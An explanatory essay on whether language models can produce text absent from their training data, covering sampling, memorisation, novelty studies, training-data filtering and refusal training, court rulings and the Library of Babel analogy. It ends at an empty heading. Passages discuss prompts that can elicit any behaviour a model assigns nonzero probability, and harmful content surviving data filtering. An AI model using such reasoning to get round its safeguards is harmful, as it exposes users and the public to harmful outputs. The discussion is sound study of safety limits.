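# Whether a language model can reach outputs absent from its training data, and what this means for harm

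## How language models produce text, and two opposite views of what they contain

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes which pieces of text are likely to come next. It writes essays, computer code and answers to questions by repeating this step. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing, called the training corpus, but much of what it then writes appears nowhere in that corpus. If a developer keeps harmful material out of the corpus, can the model still produce it? There are two opposite answers, and each starts from facts about how the program works.

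### From tokens to text

Before a model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 152,000 for the company's model Beam. Because the vocabulary includes parts of words and single characters, a string of tokens can spell any word, including new ones.

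Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of an opening that calls for the name of Germany's capital. "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a far smaller one still. The distribution is often flatter. Barolo suggests that after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

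The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of a text, or when it reaches a length limit. Both the user's prompt and the model's own earlier output therefore affect every new token. Reasoning systems use this by writing out intermediate steps first, so that the final answer builds on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these systems with large recent gains in mathematics and coding.

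The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given". The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Even an ordinary paragraph is therefore unlikely, because the model could have produced so many others.

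A program can pick the next token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this maximises the probability of each next token but not of the text as a whole. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "participants" would come up about 8 times in 100. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities before the draw. The program raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" is 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 it is about 7 times as likely, and at a temperature of 2 only 1.6 times. Temperatures close to zero give nearly the same result as greedy decoding, and very high ones make all tokens almost equally likely.

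Temperature never reduces a token's probability to zero, because the model's last step turns raw scores into probabilities with an exponential function, whose value is always positive. Other settings remove improbable tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. The same model can therefore have some chance of writing a given text under one setting and none under another.

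### Pretraining, post-training and refusals

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them to process any one token. In pretraining, the model computes a next-token distribution at each position in the training corpus, and the training software changes the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens. Most pretraining text comes from the web. In Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens that Barolo describes, 85.3% comes from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages. Developers usually add computer code, books, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

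Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and treats even an instruction as a passage to complete. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring program rates them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make highly rated responses more probable. The ratings are often based on human judgements about which of several answers is best. Both steps change the model's parameters, and so its next-token distributions, rather than adding a separate set of rules.

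Developers use the same methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests. For Beam, Reflection AI first gave a model a written safety policy and had it write candidate answers. It discarded candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, then trained on rewritten versions of the rest, with the policy left out. Next, it used reinforcement learning, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. An automated judge passed the model when it refused or redirected harmful requests and when it answered harmless ones.

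In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. During development, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms but cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage, which merged the safety training with the model's other skills, reversed part of the gain in refusals and most of the loss in compliance. On this evidence, refusal is a tendency that training can strengthen or weaken, and it makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible.

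### Latent space and what the parameters hold

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its successive layers then recompute that vector based on the surrounding tokens. The latent space is the set of all internal states these vectors can take. Barolo gives the example of the word "bank" in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". The word starts as the same vector in both sentences, but by the last layer the two vectors are far apart, because "river" has shifted one and "money" and "deposited" have shifted the other. The model computes these states anew for every input, and the latent space does not contain a list of finished texts.

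A model samples from probability distributions rather than looking up entries in a knowledge base, and its parameters are not a store of documents. The model in Beam's case had about 47 tokens of training text for every parameter, far too many for the parameters to hold the corpus word for word. Some products attach a searchable index to the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* notes that this index stores real copies, but it is a separate component.

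Models can still recite some of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models emit more of this text verbatim when the model is larger, when a passage occurs more often in the corpus, and when the prompt is longer. The model's parameters make each next word of such a passage highly probable once the right opening is in place; the passage is not stored as a file inside the model.

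### Open and closed weights

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed-weight model runs on its developer's computers and users reach it only through the developer's service. Beam is open-weight. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that more than half of commercially available models were open-weight in April 2025. The developer of a closed model can set the sampling options, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw the model. People who download an open model can choose their own settings and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall an open model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

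Developers who release a model's weights seldom release its training data. A few do, such as the research institute AI2 with its OLMo 2 models. For most other models, an outsider who gets a surprising answer cannot check whether it was already in the training data.

### The filtering argument

The view that only what went in can come out runs like this:

1. A model gets everything it has from its training corpus.
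2. It can therefore produce only what was in the corpus.
3. A developer can take the harmful text out of the corpus before training.
4. A model trained on what remains therefore cannot produce harmful text.

Some credible claims are close to the first two premises. Barolo writes that a model can reproduce only patterns it has encountered. Developers also act on the third premise. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how they filter out harmful content, and they call such filtering a crucial component of safe models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) likewise treats safe pretraining data as a condition for a safer model. For Beam, Reflection AI removed "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future models. But it also gave Beam refusal training, which would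 have little purpose if filtering alone could make a model harmless.

A text can be absent from the corpus even when everything needed to write it is present. For example, a corpus may hold thousands of sonnets and thousands of dishwasher manuals but no sonnet about a dishwasher. If premise 2 is about particular texts, it is false, since models routinely combine what they have learned into new texts. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) gives an example from image generation, pictures of Darth Vader in a bike accident in the English town of Telford, and describes them as combining and transforming information from across the training data. Premise 2 is far more plausible if it is about patterns in a broad sense, such as facts, styles and ways of putting things together. But then premise 3 is in doubt, because deleting the harmful texts may leave the patterns behind in harmless ones.

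How much this matters may depend on the kind of harm. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) hypothesizes that filtering training data can remove precise technical knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity. Premise 1 also leaves out the prompt, where a user can supply material that isn't in the corpus.

### The futility argument

The opposite view starts from the mathematics of sampling:

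1. At every step, every token has a probability above zero.
2. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text within the length limit has a probability above zero.
3. A text with a probability above zero is already in the model, and a user can reach it.
4. Some of these texts are harmful.
5. Every model therefore contains every harmful text, and restricting models is futile.

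Bottou and Schölkopf's *Borges and AI* (2023) fits this view. It pictures a perfect language model as a way of moving through an infinite collection of plausible texts, and compares people who want to cleanse models with the Purifiers in Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", who destroy books in a library that seems to hold every possible one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) supports a similar conclusion formally. It proves, within a simplified mathematical framework, that for any behaviour a model has some chance of showing, there are prompts that bring it out.

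Premise 1 holds for sampling with temperature alone and fails for greedy decoding, top-k and top-p. This is a smaller problem for open-weight models, because their users can choose the settings. Premise 3 matters more to the argument, and whether it holds depends on what "in" and "reach" mean.

Two courts have disagreed over what a model contains. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge found that the model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Smackdown by a German Court Hints at What's Next for AI*. A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, the court reasoned that it did not matter that the lyrics existed only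 as probability values spread across many parameters, because the model could reproduce them recognisably.

The Munich court compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's output, and according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it ruled out coincidence because the songs were too long and complex. The court thus based its conclusion about what the model contains on the model's output. Neither ruling is final. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the Munich judgment as under appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its own case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

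Even the Munich court's broad notion of containing a text is much narrower than the one in premise 3. Under the court's notion, the model had to produce the lyrics in recognisable form. The futility argument requires only that the text have a probability above zero, and a program that picked every token at random would meet that condition for every text ever written.

"Reach" has a similar range of meanings. A text that appears in half of a model's answers has a probability above zero, and so does one that would take more attempts than anyone could pay for. If reaching a text means only that success is possible, premise 3 is true of both. But restriction is futile only if a real user, with limited time and money, can get the harmful text and recognise it among everything else the model might write.

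## What counts as absent from the training data

The filtering argument rests on its second premise, that a model can produce only what was in its training corpus. Whether the premise is true depends on what it takes for something to be missing from a corpus. An output can be missing in four senses, which run from weakest to strongest:

1. New wording: the exact sequence of tokens appears nowhere in the corpus.
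2. New meaning: no passage in the corpus says the same thing, in any words or any language.
3. New combination: every part of the output appears in the corpus, but no passage puts the parts together.
4. Unstated conclusion: no passage states the claim, but things that the corpus does state imply it.

An output is unseen if it is absent in any of these senses. A paraphrase of an encyclopedia entry is new only in wording. The sonnet about a dishwasher is a new combination. As an example of an unstated conclusion, suppose one web page gives a bridge's weight limit as 10 tonnes and another gives a lorry's weight as 12 tonnes. Together they imply that the lorry is too heavy for the bridge, even if no page mentions both.

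The senses overlap. Anything new in meaning is also new in wording, because a passage repeated word for word has the same meaning. New combinations and unstated conclusions are both new in meaning, and many conclusions combine facts from several places. But a conclusion, unlike a sonnet about a dishwasher, can be false, so a model that reliably reaches correct unstated conclusions does more than combine parts.

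Content that the corpus neither states nor implies, such as the four-digit code of a stranger's phone, falls outside all four senses. A model can print that code, since it can print all 10,000 possible codes. But the corpus doesn't make the right code more probable than the others, and the output doesn't show which code is right. The model can only guess unless the user supplies the missing information.

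### Counting new sequences of words

New wording is the easiest kind of absence to measure. Researchers split a generated text into n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens, and look each one up in the training corpus. The result depends heavily on n. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs but about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten, far more than any corpus could hold. Long sequences are therefore nearly always new, whether a person or a model writes them, so a count of new sequences is hard to interpret without human text to compare it with.

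In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) measured how many word sequences in model-written text were new, meaning absent from the training data. They gave several small models and OpenAI's GPT-2 passages held out from training, had each model write about 1,000 more words, and compared the results with the human author's continuation. For the models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, 17% to 22% were new, compared with 31%. Most of the models' sequences of five or more words were new, and at the longer lengths the models' text had a higher share of new sequences than the human text.

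The models also sometimes copied, and several of GPT-2's outputs reproduced more than 1,000 consecutive words of its corpus. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the corpus caused this. Three of the models reproduced the same 100-word passage, which appeared 56 times in their training data, in formulaic Wikipedia articles about the Boat Race, a rowing contest.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, found nearly the reverse pattern in Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public corpus about 30 times the size of GPT-2's. In the largest model's output, 8% of token pairs were new, compared with 5% in human text. For sequences of more than four tokens, the model's output was less novel than human text. For example, 93% of its ten-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in human text.

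The two studies disagree about longer sequences mainly because they used different human text. McCoy and colleagues took theirs from the same collections as the training data. Merrill and colleagues examined held-out text of this kind from the Pile and found that a quarter of the documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data, and that 2.4% appeared there in full. Matches this long are very unlikely to be coincidences. The Pile contained duplicate documents, and some copies ended up in the held-out portion. Duplicates make human writing look less original than it is, and a model more original by comparison. Pythia also appeared more novel than this held-out text at every length. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared it with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date.

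The Wikipedia data in the earlier study probably had the same flaw. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, reported that about 9% of the eight-word sequences in the data's test portion also appeared in its training portion. One of the 60 test articles was also in the training portion.

Sampling settings may explain part of the difference for short sequences. McCoy and colleagues sampled from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step (top-k sampling), while Merrill and colleagues mostly sampled from the full distribution. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the sampling, Pythia's short sequences became less novel than human ones too.

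By either study's figures, most of what a model writes is new at the length of a sentence, so the filtering argument's second premise is false for wording. A model can also write something new while giving every token a high probability. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, collected 4,701 six-token stretches in which Pythia had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of them appeared in the Pile. The true share may be higher, because the search tool split text into tokens differently from the model and could have missed some matches.

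Text can be absent from the training data word for word and still be only superficially new. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Given the first half of a 50-token passage, their 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete about 150,000 such passages word for word. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and retrained from scratch. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

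Liu and colleagues traced a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one in the corpus. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target passage. The retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages, and these were largely simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. No single value of n, the number of consecutive shared tokens that counts as a match, settles whether a text was in the corpus, because a large n misses near-copies and a small n treats unrelated texts as copies when they share stock phrases.

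### Measuring new meaning

To get past wording, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared what a model writes with the passages closest to it in content. They used an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a vector so that passages with similar content get similar vectors. They define the novelty of an output y as

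min over all d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here C is the corpus, d is a passage in it and φ is the embedding. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. An output's novelty is therefore its distance from the closest passage.

Davydov and colleagues applied this idea to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public corpora. For each output, they retrieved the 100 closest chunks of the corpus and compared pieces of the output, 50 to 500 tokens long, with them. Then they divided the similarity scores by the median score of human text from outside the corpus. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as human writing, and a lower score means it is more novel.

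When the models continued a human document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without one, both stayed closer to their corpora, especially in short outputs. Nonsense would score as highly novel, so a further question-answering experiment counted only correct answers. Answers to school mathematics problems were close to the corpus, while answers to questions about common misconceptions were further from it. Training SmolLM2 to follow instructions made its answers more novel, and the larger version gave less novel answers than the smaller one.

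However, a similarity score is an imperfect measure of meaning. A sentence and its negation share a subject and nearly all their words, so their vectors can be close even though their meanings are opposite. Davydov and colleagues treat novelty as a matter of degree and use the scores to compare groups of outputs, not to decide whether a particular output came from the corpus.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from AI2, for "semantic duplicates" of test problems. These are training items that are worded differently from a test problem but teach a model what it needs to solve it. They used similarity only to find candidate pairs, then had a language model judge each pair. In one pair, both programs flatten a nested list, one with a loop and the other with a function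 that calls itself.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. The search covered all of the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the full corpus probably contains more duplicates. Standard filters, most of which look for shared strings, removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. Similarity scores were also only a rough guide, since even among pairs with a cosine above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

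Spiesberger and colleagues use a broad definition, which includes training items that pose a more general problem than the test. A narrower definition would give lower figures. Even so, a developer who deletes a text by searching for its wording can easily leave its content in the corpus.

A newer measure, *GENIE* (2026), replaces the single similarity score with separate features of a text, identified through questions specific to the prompt. In tests on creative writing, the scores changed with these features and stayed stable under paraphrase. The scores are relative to a population of texts that the researcher chooses. A plot twist could be rare in that population but common in the training corpus, so a high score does not by itself show that anything was absent from the corpus.

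### Hard cases

Some outputs are absent from the training data in one of the four senses but not in another. One example is a sum that nobody has printed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3 on 2,000 additions with numbers of up to three digits and searched its training data for the same problems. They found only 17 of them, yet GPT-3 answered 80.2% correctly. They also found only 2 of 2,000 subtractions, and it answered 94.2% of those correctly.

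The answers themselves were hardly new, since a number such as 775 must appear in the corpus many times, but the link between each question and its answer was missing. The rules of arithmetic imply that link, so a correct answer is an unstated conclusion. The researchers searched only for sums written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and some problems may have appeared in other forms, such as tables. But this is unlikely to account for 1,600 correct additions.

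A translation of a passage in the corpus has new wording but the same meaning. An n-gram search would miss it, except for any names and numbers that stay the same. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus machine-translated across 36 languages, lists translated variants as one way a corpus can overlap with a test. Its developers checked for overlap in their own training experiment by searching the English source documents, where shared wording would still show.

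It is harder to say whether French was absent from GPT-2's training data. Radford and colleagues had removed non-English web pages from the corpus, but the model could still translate a little. They put some English sentences with French translations in the prompt, then measured the output by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French and 11.5 when translating into English. The best system at the time that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5 when translating into English.

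A language detector then found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40-gigabyte corpus. The corpus had no whole pages in French, but some English pages quoted French phrases, sometimes with a translation. For example, one page gave "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and its meaning in English. GPT-2's French sentences may have been new, but the corpus and the prompt supplied material for building them.

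Leftovers like these are common in large corpora. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that the non-English text in an "English" corpus can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens even when it makes up less than 1% of the corpus. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite GPT-2's French as a sign that models can learn a capability from short sequences inside other documents. They therefore argue for filtering out individual tokens, since removing whole documents to catch a few short sequences would also remove a lot of harmless text.

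Even a small amount of relevant text left in the training data can have a large effect. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models on equal amounts of English and one other language. Removing the documents that mixed the two, about 2% of the corpus, cut the average BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about 14% of those removed and 0.3% of the corpus, raised the score to 20.2. These models were trained on 60 billion tokens of each language, far more French than GPT-2 had, so the translations may mainly have connected two languages that the models had already learned.

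The last case is text that a model meets only as an example of what not to say. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with made-up passwords on a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters. Each password had 16 tokens, drawn from a set of 26. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Roger trained the model to produce random passwords after the word "regular".
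2. Further training made 2,560 particular passwords very improbable after "regular". The model saw each of them 60 times, always as something to avoid.
3. Roger then trained the model to produce 95% of those passwords after a different word, "reverse".
4. The test was whether the remaining 5%, which the model had never had any reason to produce, also became more probable after "reverse".

They did, by 13% on average compared with random guessing, and the effect held up across eight runs. A random guess at such a password is right about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, so a 13% improvement still leaves the model with almost no chance of producing one. The effect appeared only in some models, and only when Roger froze half of the network during part of the training and kept the share of untrained passwords below a quarter.

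These passwords were not absent from the training data in any of the four senses, but no example rewarded the model for producing them. The experiment shows that training a model to avoid a text can also teach it something about that text, which other training may then bring out. Roger concludes that developers should limit sensitive information even in examples that only show the model what to avoid. The same caution applies to safety training that includes harmful answers as bad examples.

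### Why absence is hard to prove

To prove that something was absent from a corpus, a researcher has to search the whole corpus for every form the content could take, whereas one matching passage proves that it was present. Assuming absence without a search is unreliable. McCoy and colleagues checked all 92 basic irregular English verbs and found the wrong regular form of every one, such as "becomed" and "teached", in GPT-2's corpus. Some studies of how children learn language had assumed that nobody hears such forms, so that a child who uses them must have invented them.

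Developers can miss matches in their own data too. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that AI2 used to train a version of Olmo 3. AI2 had also reported the model's results on those puzzles and has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data were public.

Only the company that holds a closed corpus can search it, so outside researchers sometimes search a public collection that probably resembles it. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for Meta's Llama 2, and notes that matches in the substitute are not confirmed training examples. A failed search is even less conclusive, because the hidden corpus may contain documents that the substitute lacks.

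An outsider can also test the model itself by giving it the start of a text and checking whether it continues word for word. A success doesn't prove that the text was in the training data, since the results of Liu and colleagues show that the model may have seen only near-copies. They also built training sets that shared no n-gram of a chosen length with a target text, and models trained on them could still complete it. A failure is even weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models cannot recite most of their training text.

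The most reliable way to establish absence is to delete the material and then train a new model, as Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues did. This is expensive for the largest models, and the filter may miss some of the material. For a model that already exists, the best candidates are outputs that could not have been in the corpus when training ended, such as a proof of a problem that was still open. Dates also help with ordinary texts, but a later date rules out only copied wording, because an article written after training can repeat what older pages said.

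## Whether every possible text is already in the model

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it assigns a probability above zero. The claim in the futility argument that the support includes every text is nearly true. But a program that picks tokens at random has the same support, so being in the support doesn't make a text available to a user.

### Why every text has some probability

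The function that turns a model's scores into next-token probabilities is called softmax. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, give its formula, which in simpler notation is

P(token t) = exp(sₜ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n tokens in the vocabulary, and exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, which is always positive. A token that scores 20 points below the highest-scoring token is about 500 million times less likely, but its probability isn't zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it isn't zero either. This doesn't depend on training, since a model whose parameters are still random also gives every text a probability above zero.

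Training discourages the model from giving any token a probability too close to zero. The model's error on each token is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and this error grows without limit as P approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that models therefore put a little probability on every word. It idealises a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a small share of a nearly uniform distribution. If this is right, many texts have nonzero probability only because training penalises probabilities near zero, and not because the model has learned anything that makes them plausible.

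### The exceptions

Top-k and top-p sampling set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with "Donald". GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes every other word and cannot produce a story that begins "Donald Duck".

Such cut-offs often exclude words that people use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and checked whether the cut-offs would have kept each token. Keeping only the 10 likeliest tokens excluded 18% of the writers' choices. Keeping the 50 likeliest excluded 8%, as did top-p sampling with a total of 0.9. If each token independently had an 8% chance of exclusion, only about 1 in 17 million human-written passages of 200 tokens would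 contain no excluded tokens. The true share may be quite different because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues note, exclusions can depend on one another. The model may also be able to produce an excluded passage's content in different words.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small enough probability rounds to zero. This prevents a model from producing a text only when the probability of a single token rounds to zero, which in common 32-bit arithmetic takes a score roughly 100 points below the highest-scoring token's. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, conclude that some sequences could never come out. In their example, a model picks at random from 32,000 tokens, so the probability of any 71-token text is about 10⁻³²⁰, and the computed value for a 72-token text is zero. But a program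 that samples text draws one token at a time and doesn't need to multiply their probabilities together, so it can still write the 72-token text.

Greedy decoding raises a different problem, because it always picks the highest-scoring token, and some tokens may never score highest after any prompt. The model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches the model's current internal state. If one token's vector is exactly halfway between those of two others, its score is always the average of theirs (ignoring a constant that some models add), so it can never be higher than both. This can happen because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the vectors have dimensions.

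Grivas and colleagues searched 150 public models for such tokens and found them in 13, all of them translation models. The seven language models they tested had none. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were recognisable word stems. All the affected tokens still have a probability above zero, so sampling can produce them.

For open-weight models at least, these exceptions leave the first two premises of the futility argument largely intact.

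### How small the probabilities are

Two texts can both be in a model's support, meaning that the model gives each a nonzero probability, yet differ enormously in how likely the model is to produce them. Suppose a model gives each token of a 200-token text, about a long paragraph, a probability of 0.3. The whole text then has a probability of 0.3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. A billion computers that each wrote a billion such texts per second for the age of the universe would have a chance of about 10⁻⁶⁹ of producing it once. If each token instead has a probability of 0.95, the text comes up about once in 29,000 attempts, which a determined user could manage.

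Cooper and colleagues measured such probabilities for a novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model up to 800 tokens of the book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. Apart from the copyright notice, only one of about 62,000 passages had a probability above 10⁻¹⁶. By contrast, the same model had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that a few opening words were enough to extract nearly the whole book.

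These figures are for exact wordings, but a user who wants information rarely cares about the wording. The probability that a model expresses some content is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and this sum can be large even when each text is very improbable. For example, suppose that at each of 200 steps a model has three interchangeable tokens, each with a probability of 0.33, and that any other token would spoil the text. Any one wording has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁶. But the model picks one of the three tokens with a probability of 0.99 at each step, so it expresses the content in 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its attempts.

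In real texts, an early choice of words limits later ones. Even so, a very low probability for one version of a harmful text is weak evidence that the model can't produce its content, because the probability of the content is the sum over all its versions. The exception is content with only one form, such as a password.

### The Library of Babel

The library in Borges's story holds every possible book of a fixed size. *Does network complexity help organize Babel's library?* (2014) puts the number of books at 25 to the power of 1,312,000, of which only a minimal share make sense. Deckers, Fröbe and colleagues (2023), in *The Infinite Index*, trace the idea to the German writer Kurd Laßwitz, whose earlier "Universal Library" holds every book of a million characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters, that makes 10 to the power of 2,000,000 books.

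Without cut-offs, a model's support is a library of this kind, and it includes every false version of every true text. Bottou and Schölkopf make the same point about their narrower collection of plausible texts, where nothing marks which are true.

The comparison fails because the library gives every book equal weight, while a model's probabilities for two texts of the same length can differ by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ or more. Those differences contain everything the model has learned. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) points out that the complete library contains essentially no information, because the words "all possible books" describe it fully. Information is added only when someone picks out a particular book. With so many books, an address that identifies one has to be about as long as the book, so a reader who knew the address would already have the equivalent of the text.

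Deckers and colleagues suggest that a generative model is both an index to such a library and a search engine for it. A user types a short phrase and gets a document that probably relates to it, whereas someone with only the library would have to search through gibberish. Their paper is about image generators, but they think the idea applies in principle to documents of all kinds.

However, a search of an ordinary index returns nothing when no existing document matches, whereas a generative model produces something for every request, whether or not it has learned anything relevant. A fluent answer therefore doesn't show that the model had the information the user wanted. Deckers and colleagues themselves consider image generators unsuitable for people who want to learn facts, because the pictures aren't tied to the real world. Language models are more suitable when their training makes true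 answers more probable than false ones, but the index comparison doesn't explain when that happens.

### Libraries or librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library does, or can also write something new, as a librarian can. They call the library view "bibliotechnism". On this view, models are cultural technologies, like printing presses, with no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. Their text has meaning only because the human writing behind it does, just as a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did.

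Lederman and Mahowald argue that this view can account for new sentences. They imagine a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has a meaning, which comes from the original words and the way a person combined them. They contrast this with a program that picks single words at random and happens to print a sentence that looks sensible. In their view, that sentence means nothing, like letters that the wind has blown into sand. The same would be true of most of the texts in a model's support.

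Lederman and Mahowald find newly coined names harder to explain. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Probably nobody had ever used it for him, in which case the name couldn't have inherited that reference from the training data, but they didn't check this against a corpus. They also propose a harder test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, so that the things named are new too.

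A defender of the library view could say that the reference comes from people at some other point. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people whose feedback shaped the model. But a model without such training could probably do the task too.
- The model's creators, who meant its words to have meaning. But the same model could have been built only to score sentences, and its output would seem just as meaningful.
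- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could happen to produce the same prompt.
- The reader. They find this the most promising reply, but it has trouble distinguishing the model's text from the letters in the sand, which a reader could understand equally well.

Some philosophers hold that anything whose behaviour is best explained by beliefs and intentions really has them. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, if this theory is right, the names that language models coin are some evidence that the models have beliefs and intentions. They don't claim to have shown that the theory is right.

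What a model contains doesn't depend on whether it has beliefs. The facts about Robespierre were almost certainly in the training data, and the user asked for an invented name. The model's answer created a new link between the name Marion Starlight and Robespierre. Borges's library also holds a page about Marion Starlight, but nothing connects that page to Robespierre. The example counts against treating an output as a book already on a shelf, but it doesn't show that a model can supply facts about the world that its training data neither state nor imply.

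### Who supplies the information

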